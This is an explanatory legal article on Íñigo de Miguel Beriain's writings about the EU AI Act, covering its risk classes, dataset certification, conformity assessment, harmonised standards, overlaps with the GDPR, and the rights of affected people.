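# Íñigo de Miguel Beriain on the EU AI Act and its risk-based approach

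## The AI Act and de Miguel Beriain's writings on it

Íñigo de Miguel Beriain is a legal scholar and bioethicist at the University of the Basque Country. Since 2022 he has published on the European Union's AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk each use poses. He accepts this risk-based approach. In *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022), he, Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues judged it adequate because preventive measures can cost more than the harm they avert. However, he and his co-authors doubt that the Act's checks are independent enough, fit existing data protection and medical device law, or suit systems that keep changing after release.

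De Miguel Beriain came to AI from bioethics. Ikerbasque's *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain*, a profile by the Basque science foundation behind his research professorship, places him in the Chair in Law and the Human Genome, a research group in the University of the Basque Country's Department of Public Law. He worked earlier at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, and at universities in Kraków, Trento and Pisa. His 2003 thesis at UNED was an ethical and legal analysis of the embryo and biotechnology. The University of the Basque Country's *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain*, a staff record, adds a thesis on human dignity beyond anthropocentrism (2014) and one on the ethical and social impact of new technologies in biomedical practice (2021), while Ikerbasque dates his doctorate in philosophy to 2017. The university's *European controls to mitigate bias in AI healthcare systems are inadequate* (2025)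 credits him with seven books and more than two hundred articles and chapters. The AI Act is one of many subjects he writes about. Three of the four 2024 titles in science.eus' *Publications de Iñigo de Miguel Beriain* deal with gene editing or embryo research, and the fourth deals with AI in forensic work.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and it covers systems sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. The duties it imposes depend more on a system's purpose than on its technique. It imposes no special duties for an image classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but many for a similar one that examines moles for signs of melanoma. The Act is usually summarised as having four levels of risk.

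| Level | What the Act does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibits the practice (Article 5) | Social scoring; manipulation that causes significant harm; live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions |
| High risk | Allows the system on the market only if it meets requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others | Diagnostic software; systems that rank job applicants |
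| Limited risk | Requires disclosure (Article 50) | Chatbots; deepfakes |
| Minimal risk | Sets no specific requirements for the system | Spam filters; AI in video games |

The Act's risk levels can overlap, although trade journals such as Clinical Trials Arena, in *Pharma's AI prospects get nudged into the future with EU's AI Act*, present them as separate. A chatbot that helps diagnose patients, for example, can be high-risk and also have to tell patients that they are talking to a machine. A further set of rules covers general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are one example. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added one during the negotiations.

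Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers a system that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product safety laws in Annex I (on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, for instance), if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI software that helps a dermatologist judge moles is high-risk under this rule. Medical device law puts software that informs a diagnosis above the lowest risk class, so it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates for such work. A step counter for general fitness is not a medical device, so the rule does not cover it.

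Article 6(2) classifies a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, regardless of product law. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Emergency patient triage is listed under essential services, so one hospital may well own systems that are high-risk under different provisions. Article 6(3), which was not in the 2021 proposal, lets a provider exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself, and must document it and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

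The provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, has the heaviest duties. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, write the technical documentation and keep monitoring the system after sale. Before sale, the system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Either the provider or a notified body carries out the assessment, depending on the kind of system. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties: to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs. (The proposal and commentaries from before 2024 call the deployer the "user".) When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the hospital is a deployer and the patient is neither a deployer nor a provider. If the hospital builds its own tool and puts it to use under its own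 name, it becomes a provider.

Two older laws apply alongside the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs when organisations may process personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, and what rights those people have. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, governs the safety and performance of medical devices, including software, before sale and during use. Diagnostic software trained on patients' records can fall under all three laws, and much of de Miguel Beriain's commentary concerns where they overlap.

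### From proposal to law

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament did so in June 2023, as Cotino Hueso (2024) describes in *Aproximación y claves del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea*. Presno Linera (2023), in *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial» europea*, follows the draft to the political agreement of 8 December 2023. Parliament voted for the text on 13 March 2024. A note by the law firm Pérez-Llorca, *La primera regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial ya está aquí* (2024), gives that day as the date of adoption, but the Council did not give its final approval until May. The final law, the European Union's *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), is dated 13 June 2024. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

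The AI Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force. *EU AI Act Key Considerations for the Life Sciences Sector* (2025) gives the start dates as 2 February 2025 for the prohibitions, 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models and 2 August 2026 for most of the rest. The Act as adopted allowed another year, until August 2027, for products that enter the high-risk class through Article 6(1). In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

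De Miguel Beriain's texts on the AI Act date from both before and after its adoption, which affects how far each counts as criticism of the law in force. In July 2022, even the Council had not yet settled its position. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues knew the wording would change, and wrote that they tried not to stick too closely to the drafts.

### The texts

De Miguel Beriain wrote on machine learning in medicine before the AI Act was proposed, often with Guillermo Lazcoz Moratinos, a researcher at the same university from 2017 to 2021. A second staff record, the University of the Basque Country's *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain*, lists eight joint publications between 2018 and 2023, including a 2020 article on the ethical, legal and social issues of machine learning in EU health care.

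His longest text on the proposal is the study that the European Parliamentary Research Service published in July 2022. The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), the body through which the European Parliament commissions studies on new technologies, requested it for Members of Parliament and their staff. García Higuera, who managed the project for Parliament, reports in *STOA study on auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making* (2022) that the authors presented their work to the panel on 7 July. The study's opinions are the authors' own and do not represent an official position of Parliament.

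The study examines which biases arise in AI systems and what policy can do to reduce them. In statistics, "bias" means any systematic deviation, which can be harmless or even wanted. For example, a social service that gives aid only to people on low incomes is biased in this sense. In the social sense, the word implies prejudice and unfair treatment. The law has reason to fight only unfair deviations, so someone has to decide which ones are unfair.

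The study has seven authors. De Miguel Beriain and Pilar Nicolás Jiménez worked at the University of the Basque Country, and Lazcoz at CIBERER, Spain's research network for rare diseases. Their two teams consisted mainly of lawyers and philosophers. The other four, María José Rementería, Davide Cirillo, Atia Cortés and Diego Saby, came from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose team wrote the technical part. That part reviews known failures and traces how bias enters at each stage, from data collection to the use of the finished system. In one case, Google's image-recognition service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun and a similar picture with a light-skinned hand as an electronic device. The technical part is not evidence of de Miguel Beriain's own expertise or opinion. The legal analysis and policy options are closer to his field, but they are also joint work,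 and the study does not attribute passages to individual lawyers.

The legal part starts from gaps in EU anti-discrimination law and looks to the GDPR, and to the data and AI laws then in preparation, to fill them. Its executive summary announces four policy options and then lists five:

- pass no new law specifically on bias, and repair the mismatches between existing and proposed laws instead;
- prevent bias from the first stages of development;
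- create certificates for datasets;
- give the people whom an AI system affects a right to information about the data behind it;
- help companies, small ones above all, to comply with the AI Act.

The study is based on a literature review, legal analysis and exchanges with outside experts, some at events in Madrid, Vienna and online. Despite its title, it included no experiments or dataset audits, so it is much stronger as legal argument than as evidence of how well any of the five options would work. It concentrates on machine learning from well-defined datasets and leaves aside systems that draw on volatile sources such as the internet. Its recommendations therefore apply poorly to large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of web text. The adopted Act covers these models in its chapter on general-purpose models.

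In 2023, de Miguel Beriain co-wrote two texts on the proposed Act in particular fields. One, with Lazcoz, is a chapter on what the proposal might mean for automated systems in criminal law. The other is *Sesgos, IA y biomedicina*, an article in a Spanish journal of law and genetics, in which de Miguel Beriain and Mursuli Yanes (2023) ask whether European rules can catch bias in medical AI. They note that a biased system can sway a doctor's diagnosis, and cite recent analyses in which doctors repeated the system's bias after it had stopped advising them. If those analyses are right, a doctor's review of the output is a weaker safeguard than it seems. They find the EU's mechanisms sufficient at first sight. But, writing before the Act became law, they expect many of these mechanisms to miss biases that emerge once a system is on the market, where responsibility is spread over several parties.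 They therefore propose pressing developers to control bias early, because others will struggle to detect what the developer has missed.

In 2024 he turned to the adopted text, as sole author of a chapter in a Spanish treatise on the Act edited by Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Pere Simón Castellano. The chapter's title translates as "The applicability of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation to the health field and particularities of compliance with it". Megías Quirós (2025), in *Dignidad, derechos e Inteligencia Artificial en el sector biosanitario*, cites it under the name "Miguel Beriain" among works on how AI can harm rights in biomedicine. The forensic chapter of the same year considers ethical and legal questions from an EU perspective.

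The most recent of the main texts is Lazcoz and de Miguel (2025), *Is more data always better?*, published in *Bioethics*, a journal read more by ethicists than by legislators. It examines how the AI Act and the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data that was still a proposal when they wrote, try to reduce bias in medical AI. Both laws do so partly by letting developers process more sensitive data, an approach the title casts doubt on. Lazcoz is the first author, but the university's announcement of 13 May 2025 focused on de Miguel Beriain and quoted only him. The quotations are useful because they are his own words, without a co-author. He told the University of the Basque Country that complex AI systems "change over time; they are not stable", whereas current rules on medical products come from a kind of research in which almost nothing changes.

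## Risk levels, standards and certification

De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors argue for regulating AI by risk in a few sentences of the 2022 study for the European Parliamentary Research Service. They start from the cost of prevention, since somebody has to review the data, document the system and perhaps pay an outside auditor. If a bookshop's software recommends novels slightly less well to older readers, for instance, finding this out could easily cost the shop more than those readers lose by it. Requiring the same safeguards everywhere would therefore waste money, so the authors want stricter safeguards where the foreseeable harm is greater. They also expect foreseeable harm to determine whether a developer may check its own system or needs an independent audit.

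The study does not estimate how often the burden of safeguards outweighs their benefit. A few clear cases are enough to argue against uniform rules, but not to defend the Act's list of high-risk uses, which requires legislators to foresee harm from whole classes of systems, including some that nobody has built yet. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), gives a legal basis for the argument against uniform rules. EU legislation has to be proportionate, and the Act defines AI so broadly that the definition covers many harmless programs. The Commission's impact assessment concluded that duties for all of them would be disproportionate, so the risk classes have to limit which systems the duties apply to.

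De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors also note that a human recruiter may be at least as biased as hiring software. They think it is easier to find and remove racist practices in one machine than among thousands of recruiters. If they are right, a rule strict enough to keep hiring software off the market can leave applicants worse off. But they also warn that AI tends to magnify the human biases it picks up, and a widely sold system can turn down the same applicants at every firm that uses it.

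### Certifying datasets and systems

The authors want certificates for both AI systems and the datasets behind them, but the two should cover different things, because whether data are biased depends on their use. A dataset containing only women's records suits a tool for cervical cancer but would be a poor basis for a system that allocates hospital beds to both men and women. Whoever certifies the dataset cannot know what a buyer will build with it, and so cannot declare it unbiased. An AI system has a stated purpose, so an assessor can test whether a bed-allocation system, for example, treats men and women fairly.

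A dataset certificate would therefore certify a description of the data. The paper lists data structures, formats, vocabularies, classification schemes, taxonomies and code lists, all described publicly and consistently. This list comes from the proposed Data Act, an EU law on access to data, and most of it concerns how the records are written. A buyer worried about bias learns more from the questions the paper borrows from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights: where the data come from, whom they cover, who is under-represented, what is missing, and which period and places they describe. A system's certificate would cover its purpose, capabilities and limits, the data and algorithms in it, how the provider trained and tested it, and how the provider manages its risks.

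Neither certificate can rule out bias. Techniques for correcting data before training have limited effect, and a hospital can use a system built on well-described data in a way that disadvantages some patients. The authors want certifiers to tell developers and users about these limits.

The study sets out mandatory and voluntary options for dataset certification. Option 3.1 would require a certificate for every dataset used to develop a high-risk AI system. The dataset's supplier would obtain the certificate or, failing that, the system's provider would. The Act would then have to recognise dataset suppliers and give them their own duties, whereas the proposal put the data duties on the system's provider. Option 3.2 would leave certification voluntary. A provider could use a certificate as evidence that it met the data requirements, and suppliers with certificates would have an advantage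 over those without. Mandatory certification costs more but makes datasets more reliable, especially if an outside body issues the certificates.

The authors lean towards voluntary certification but do not fully commit to it. They doubt that certificates should be compulsory, yet call it imprudent to build a high-risk system on uncertified data. They expect developers to choose certified data voluntarily, and would reconsider if that did not happen. It may well not happen, since uncertified data will often be cheaper and the people whom the system later ranks have no say in the purchase. The adopted Act comes close to option 3.2. It creates no compulsory certificate for datasets, but under recital 67 providers can meet the data requirements by using third parties that offer certified compliance services, including checks on dataset integrity.

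### Who assesses a high-risk system

For AI systems, the proposal did make conformity assessment compulsory, but it let providers carry out many of these assessments themselves. De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors object mainly to this self-assessment. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for outside assessment of high-risk AI as the general rule. De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors find this appropriate, and point to similar views from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. A company that certifies its own work can set itself weak requirements, which they call "ethics washing" when they discuss datasets. In the executive summary they are more cautious, expressing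 only some doubts about self-certification and suggesting that legislators could revisit it before the Act's approval, or later if practice shows it to be too risky.

In its proposal, the Commission preferred internal checks for uses such as hiring or credit scoring, at least at first, because notified bodies knew product safety well but expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. This is a good reason to delay assessment by notified bodies but a poor one to exempt these uses permanently, because bodies that never assess hiring software will not learn how to do it.

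Article 43 of the adopted Act largely keeps the Commission's arrangement.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Product, or safety component of a product, under EU product law (diagnostic software, for example) | Whoever product law requires, often a notified body; the AI requirements become part of that assessment |
| Biometric system in Annex III (facial recognition, for example) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
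| System in the other seven areas of Annex III (hiring, education or credit scoring, for example) | The provider |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can issue where standards are missing. The authors' objection still applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Their fallback suggestion fared better, because Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to those seven areas by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

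The division in Article 43 does not follow foreseeable harm very closely. A notified body assesses software that examines moles, because medical device law already provided for this, but not software that ranks job applicants, which can shut people out of work for years. Anyone who accepts the study's argument for regulating by risk has reason to object to this, whatever they think of notified bodies.

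In July 2026 the EU amended Article 43 but left hiring and the other six areas to self-assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly changes the rules for products. Notified bodies that already work under product law may now also assess the AI requirements if national authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment also clarifies that a manufacturer does not have to use a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If product law allows companies that follow harmonised standards to self-assess, the manufacturer may still do so if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

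### The missing standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail that assessors inside or outside the company need to evaluate a system. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors pointed out in 2022 that no such standards existed for AI in the EU, and that those of international bodies might not meet the requirements of EU law. Their certification scheme needs standards for what information should accompany a dataset and for how to establish that a system's predictions are free of bias.

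In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. These included a request for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

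The first standard, EN 18286, was published in 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, which CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. A standard brings a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has checked that it reflects the law and listed it in the Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. EN 18286 met these conditions on 14 October 2026, according to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service counted it as the only harmonised standard for the Act, with the rest still in development.

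The standards that the study's scheme depends on are among those still unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists prEN 18283, on managing bias, and prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, as drafts. On this evidence, a provider in December 2026 has a harmonised standard for how it runs its organisation, but none for judging whether its data or its system's outputs are biased.

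Under Article 43, a provider of facial recognition cannot assess its own system without standards or common specifications, and must use a notified body. A provider of hiring software assesses its own system either way, but without a standard it must decide for itself whether its data are "sufficiently representative", as the Act requires. The European Union gave the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product law.

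De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors also wanted non-governmental organisations and other interested groups to help write the standards. This matters most for the standard on bias, since whoever writes it helps decide which deviations count as unfair. The Commission's 2023 request requires measures to involve small firms and societal groups, according to its research service, the Joint Research Centre. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The process is still hard to follow from outside, however. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness on 27 November 2026, in a case brought by a complainant who had questioned the Commission about the transparency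 rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC.

### Costs and small firms

More outside assessment would cost companies money. The authors cite an estimate from a 2021 study by Andrea Renda and colleagues that supported the Commission's impact assessment. At €300 an hour, a yearly audit by a notified body that takes two people two days would cost roughly €9,000. This figure is based on assumed rates and hours, and it leaves out the provider's own preparation and the sales it loses while waiting for a certificate. The fee would burden small firms most, since it equals 4.5% of annual sales of €200,000 but less than 0.1% of sales of €10 million.

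The authors do not want to add a separate law on bias to these burdens. They concede that one would give all member states the same criteria and more legal certainty. But they think the EU already has too many rules on data, and that a single law could hardly suit interview transcripts, tables of numbers and images alike. They would instead fix mismatches such as the unclear relation between certificates under the AI Act and those under the GDPR. In July 2022 they wrote that bias did not yet seem an unbearable threat, a judgement readers may not share today. The abstract on the study's official page at the European Parliamentary Research Service calls for "additional regulatory tools", which is compatible with their position only if the tools are things like certificates and guidance, and not another law.

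The authors propose public databases and subsidies to help companies, especially small ones. Public institutions would open high-quality datasets to private developers, who would spend less on reviewing and certifying data. Subsidies would mainly cover the one-off costs of entering the market. The proposed AI Act already gave small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes and required notified bodies to consider their interests when setting fees. The authors welcome both measures but do not expect them to offset all the new costs.

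The EU could require more outside checks while lowering the financial burden on companies. A subsidy of €9,000 a year would pay for the audit in the authors' example, and if ten firms train their systems on the same public dataset, it needs to be certified only once. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost, and each finished system would still need its own assessment, because a firm can use good data badly.

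Subsidies can reduce fees more easily than waiting times. Each additional category of systems that needs outside assessment adds to the work of notified bodies, and the Digital Omnibus cites delays in setting up national assessment frameworks. If the EU required outside assessment of all high-risk AI before enough qualified assessors were available, small firms would wait longer, regardless of who paid the fee. Extending the requirement gradually, starting with the Annex III uses where errors do the most harm, would serve both of the authors' aims better, and Article 43(6) already allows it.

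So far the EU has done more to lower burdens than to add checks. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept that form. It also lets all small and medium-sized firms meet the quality management system requirement in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the very smallest firms.

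### Ebers on the high-risk class

De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors largely accept the proposal's high-risk class and ask who should check the systems in it. Martin Ebers, a legal scholar at the University of Tartu, questions the class itself. He also considers regulation by risk the right approach, but argues that central parts of the Act do not follow risk. Legislators never explained what evidence they used to choose the areas listed in Annex III, and the Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. As a result, he argues, the list covers harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records, and providers must show that an exemption applies. Simple programs that follow fixed rules can face the same duties as unpredictable machine-learning systems. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" when training takes more than 10^25 operations,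 a threshold Ebers regards as a political compromise and a poor measure of danger.

Ebers also objects that the Act considers the harm a system may do without weighing it against the benefits. The 2022 study similarly insists on comparing biased software with the biased people it would replace. Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of this through guidelines, delegated acts and standards. He also complained that makers of machinery had to follow overlapping rules in the AI Act and in machinery law. The Omnibus has since addressed this by leaving AI in machinery mainly to machinery law, which the Commission must bring into line with the Act's requirements.

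If Annex III covers as many harmless tools as Ebers believes, a general duty to hire a notified body for outside assessment would apply to some of them too. The Commission can remove uses from the list, and if it did so, outside assessment of all the remaining uses would be easier to justify.

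## Data protection, human oversight and the rights of affected people

In the 2022 study for the European Parliamentary Research Service, de Miguel Beriain and his co-authors found that EU discrimination law often doesn't protect people whom an AI system treats badly. They describe an AI tool that suggests a higher price for the same product to a customer in the countryside than to one in the city. This breaks no EU discrimination rule, because those rules protect only certain characteristics, such as sex and race, and living in the countryside is not one of them.

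### Using data protection law against bias

EU directives ban discrimination by race and sex in the sale of goods and services, but they ban discrimination by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only at work. Software that ranks older rental applicants lower therefore breaks no EU directive, although national law may forbid it. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to extend the work-only bans to other areas, but the member states had still not approved it when the paper was written. It would have helped the older applicants but not the rural customer. The AI Act does not help that customer either, since retail pricing is not a high-risk use.

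The authors turn to the GDPR instead. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data fairly. The GDPR does not define fairness or tie it to a list of characteristics. The EU's Court of Justice has not defined fairness either, though it has linked it to transparency and a fair balance of interests. The authors suggest that fairness has to do with what people can reasonably expect. They argue that hardly anyone would agree to processing that harms them and spares others, so such processing looks unfair.

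As it stands, this argument is too broad. A bank that refuses a loan to someone deep in debt also harms that person and spares others, but few would call the refusal unfair. The shop could likewise reply that delivery to villages costs more. The authors recognise that fairness needs limits and want legislators to set them. They also suggest that the EDPB issue an opinion on which procedures make a decision fair. Without such guidance, courts would have to set the limits case by case, and the rural customer could not know beforehand whether a complaint would succeed.

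The other tool they take from the GDPR is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), in which an organisation examines the risks of its processing and plans measures against them before it starts. The authors want the assessment to cover bias. A hospital that tests a triage tool on past cases can discover that it ranks women too low before using it on new patients, whereas a discrimination lawsuit comes after the damage. However, the GDPR requires a DPIA only when processing is likely to pose a high risk, and a shop's pricing tool may not meet that threshold. The organisation also carries out the DPIA itself and must consult the data protection authority only if it expects a high risk to remain. The authors object to self-assessment under the AI Act but rely on it here, provided organisations perform it adequately.

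They concede that the GDPR covers only personal data, so it does not apply to training on records from which nobody can identify a person. But anonymising records does not remove their bias. If a hospital has long referred too few women for heart examinations, a model trained on its anonymised records can learn to do the same. The authors therefore want developers to assess the impact of their systems during training even when they use no personal data, and they asked for an explicit provision on this in the AI Act.

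This gap narrows when the hospital applies the finished model to a patient, because it then processes that patient's data and the GDPR applies again, although the bias is harder to remove by then. For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the Act also covers the training stage. It requires providers to examine their datasets for harmful bias, whether or not the data are personal. A pricing tool trained on anonymised sales records falls under neither the GDPR nor Article 10 during its development.

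### Mismatches between the Act and the GDPR

The authors found several mismatches between the proposal and the GDPR. The adopted Act partly addresses them through a general rule in Article 2(7), which leaves the GDPR unaffected except for two provisions, one on using sensitive data to correct bias and one on regulatory sandboxes (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, 2026). Otherwise, anyone who processes personal data for an AI system must comply with both laws in full.

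This rule largely answers the complaint that the proposal did not mention data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should process no more personal data than their purpose requires. The principle applies to AI systems whether or not the Act repeats it, and recital 69 now confirms this. In practice, providers can still face competing demands from the two laws. A provider whose skin cancer tool was trained mostly on pictures of light skin needs more pictures of dark skin to make its data representative. It can argue that these pictures are necessary, and so compatible with data minimisation, but neither law specifies how many are enough.

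Certification under the AI Act remains less well connected to certification under the GDPR. The EDPB and the EDPS had warned that a system could pass its conformity assessment, carry the CE marking, and still be used in breach of the GDPR. De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors asked legislators to clarify how certificates under the two laws relate. Annex V of the adopted Act requires the provider of a system that processes personal data to declare that the system complies with the GDPR. But the provider cannot guarantee that a hospital using the system has a legal basis for entering patient records, and the Act does not specify how a GDPR certificate affects a conformity assessment.

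The authors also expected AI supervisors to overlap with data protection authorities, and they repeated a suggestion by the EDPB and the EDPS that the data protection authorities do both jobs. The Act does this only in part. Article 74(8) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires member states to choose data protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, to supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. For most other uses, member states can choose. Medical devices normally stay with the authorities that already supervise them, so a hospital may have to answer to one authority for its diagnostic software and to another for the patient data it enters. Article 70, in Osborne Clarke's text with the amendments of July 2026, at least requires the AI authorities to have staff who understand data protection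 and fundamental rights.

The authors warned most strongly about impact assessments, fearing that DPIAs would conflict with the assessments under the AI Act and cause "considerable legal chaos". Article 27 of the adopted Act did create a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, whom this is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Much of this also belongs in a DPIA.

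The 2024 wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, provides only that the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A newer wording, in RGPD's *Article 27* on a compliance website, lets the deployer refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them in. A hospital then doesn't have to write the same analysis twice, but it still has to fulfil both duties. It must also report the results of the fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, whereas the GDPR does not require it to submit every DPIA.

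### Complaints and explanations

The proposal gave duties to companies and authorities but almost no rights to the people whom AI systems affect. De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors objected that these people, and the organisations that defend them, could neither complain to a market surveillance authority nor sue a company for breaking the rules. They also objected that providers did not have to break down a system's results by group. Without such figures, an organisation that suspects a hiring tool of rejecting too many women has little evidence to give an authority.

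Under Article 85 of the adopted Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to decide each case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. The Act also creates no individual right to sue, though it amended an EU directive to let consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches. For now, a complaint about hiring software has little legal basis under the Act, because the postponed high-risk rules do not yet apply to such software.

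The authors also wanted people affected by a system to be able to get meaningful information about the data behind it, at least the description that would come with a dataset certificate. Trade secrets could limit the detail but should not justify refusing to provide relevant information. The GDPR already gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but in the authors' view this right does not extend to training data. It also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a job applicant whom a manager rejects after reading the software's ranking may get no explanation. The authors asked legislators to cover such cases, which they call hybrid decisions.

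Article 86 meets this request in part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer for a clear explanation of a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so the right applies even if a manager made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not disclose anything about the training data. Article 13 requires providers to share relevant information about these data where appropriate, but only with deployers.

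The right in Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides it. An analysis on the website of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the GDPR takes precedence for the decisions it covers and that Article 86 can apply to those it does not. But Article 86 is limited to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and Article 27 has a similar limit.

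| System and deployer | Impact assessment (Article 27) | Explanation (Article 86) | Complaint (Article 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software in a public hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnostic software for moles in the same hospital, high-risk only under Article 6(1) | No | No | Yes |
| Hiring software in an ordinary private company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software that rates the creditworthiness of a bank's customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

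Medical devices that are high-risk only under Article 6(1) thus fall outside both provisions. If a dermatologist relies on such software and misses a melanoma, the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR's right to information about automated decisions does not help either, because a doctor made the decision. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them, but it covers only Annex III systems. The hospital still needs a DPIA if its processing is likely to pose a high risk, but the patient has to rely on national law on patients' rights. This is probably the most important part of the authors' request that the Act does not meet.

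### Human oversight and biased humans

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the Act both call for human involvement, but in different roles. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A loan officer acts as a gate if every refusal needs her approval before it takes effect. If the system refuses loans on its own and a supervisor watches and can reverse its decisions, he acts as a switch.

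Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, whereas Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a person to be able to intervene. The difference matters because a company can avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in each decision, while Article 14 continues to apply. Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in the SCHUFA case, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

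In a hospital, the same doctor often makes a diagnosis with the software's help and is also supposed to notice when the software is wrong. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, because someone who has formed her judgement through a system is badly placed to check that system independently. Lazcoz Moratinos (2026), in *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial en la asistencia sanitaria*, considers data protection and medical device law insufficient to secure oversight throughout a system's life, and looks to the AI Act to connect the two. In his analysis, human intervention in clinical decisions is meaningful under the GDPR only if the person intervening has the authority and competence to change the system's result and does not just apply its results routinely.

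De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors maintain that people can be more biased than the software, which would make oversight harder still. They do not measure how often this is so, but if it is even sometimes true, an overseer can either accept a biased output or replace a sound one with her own biased judgment.

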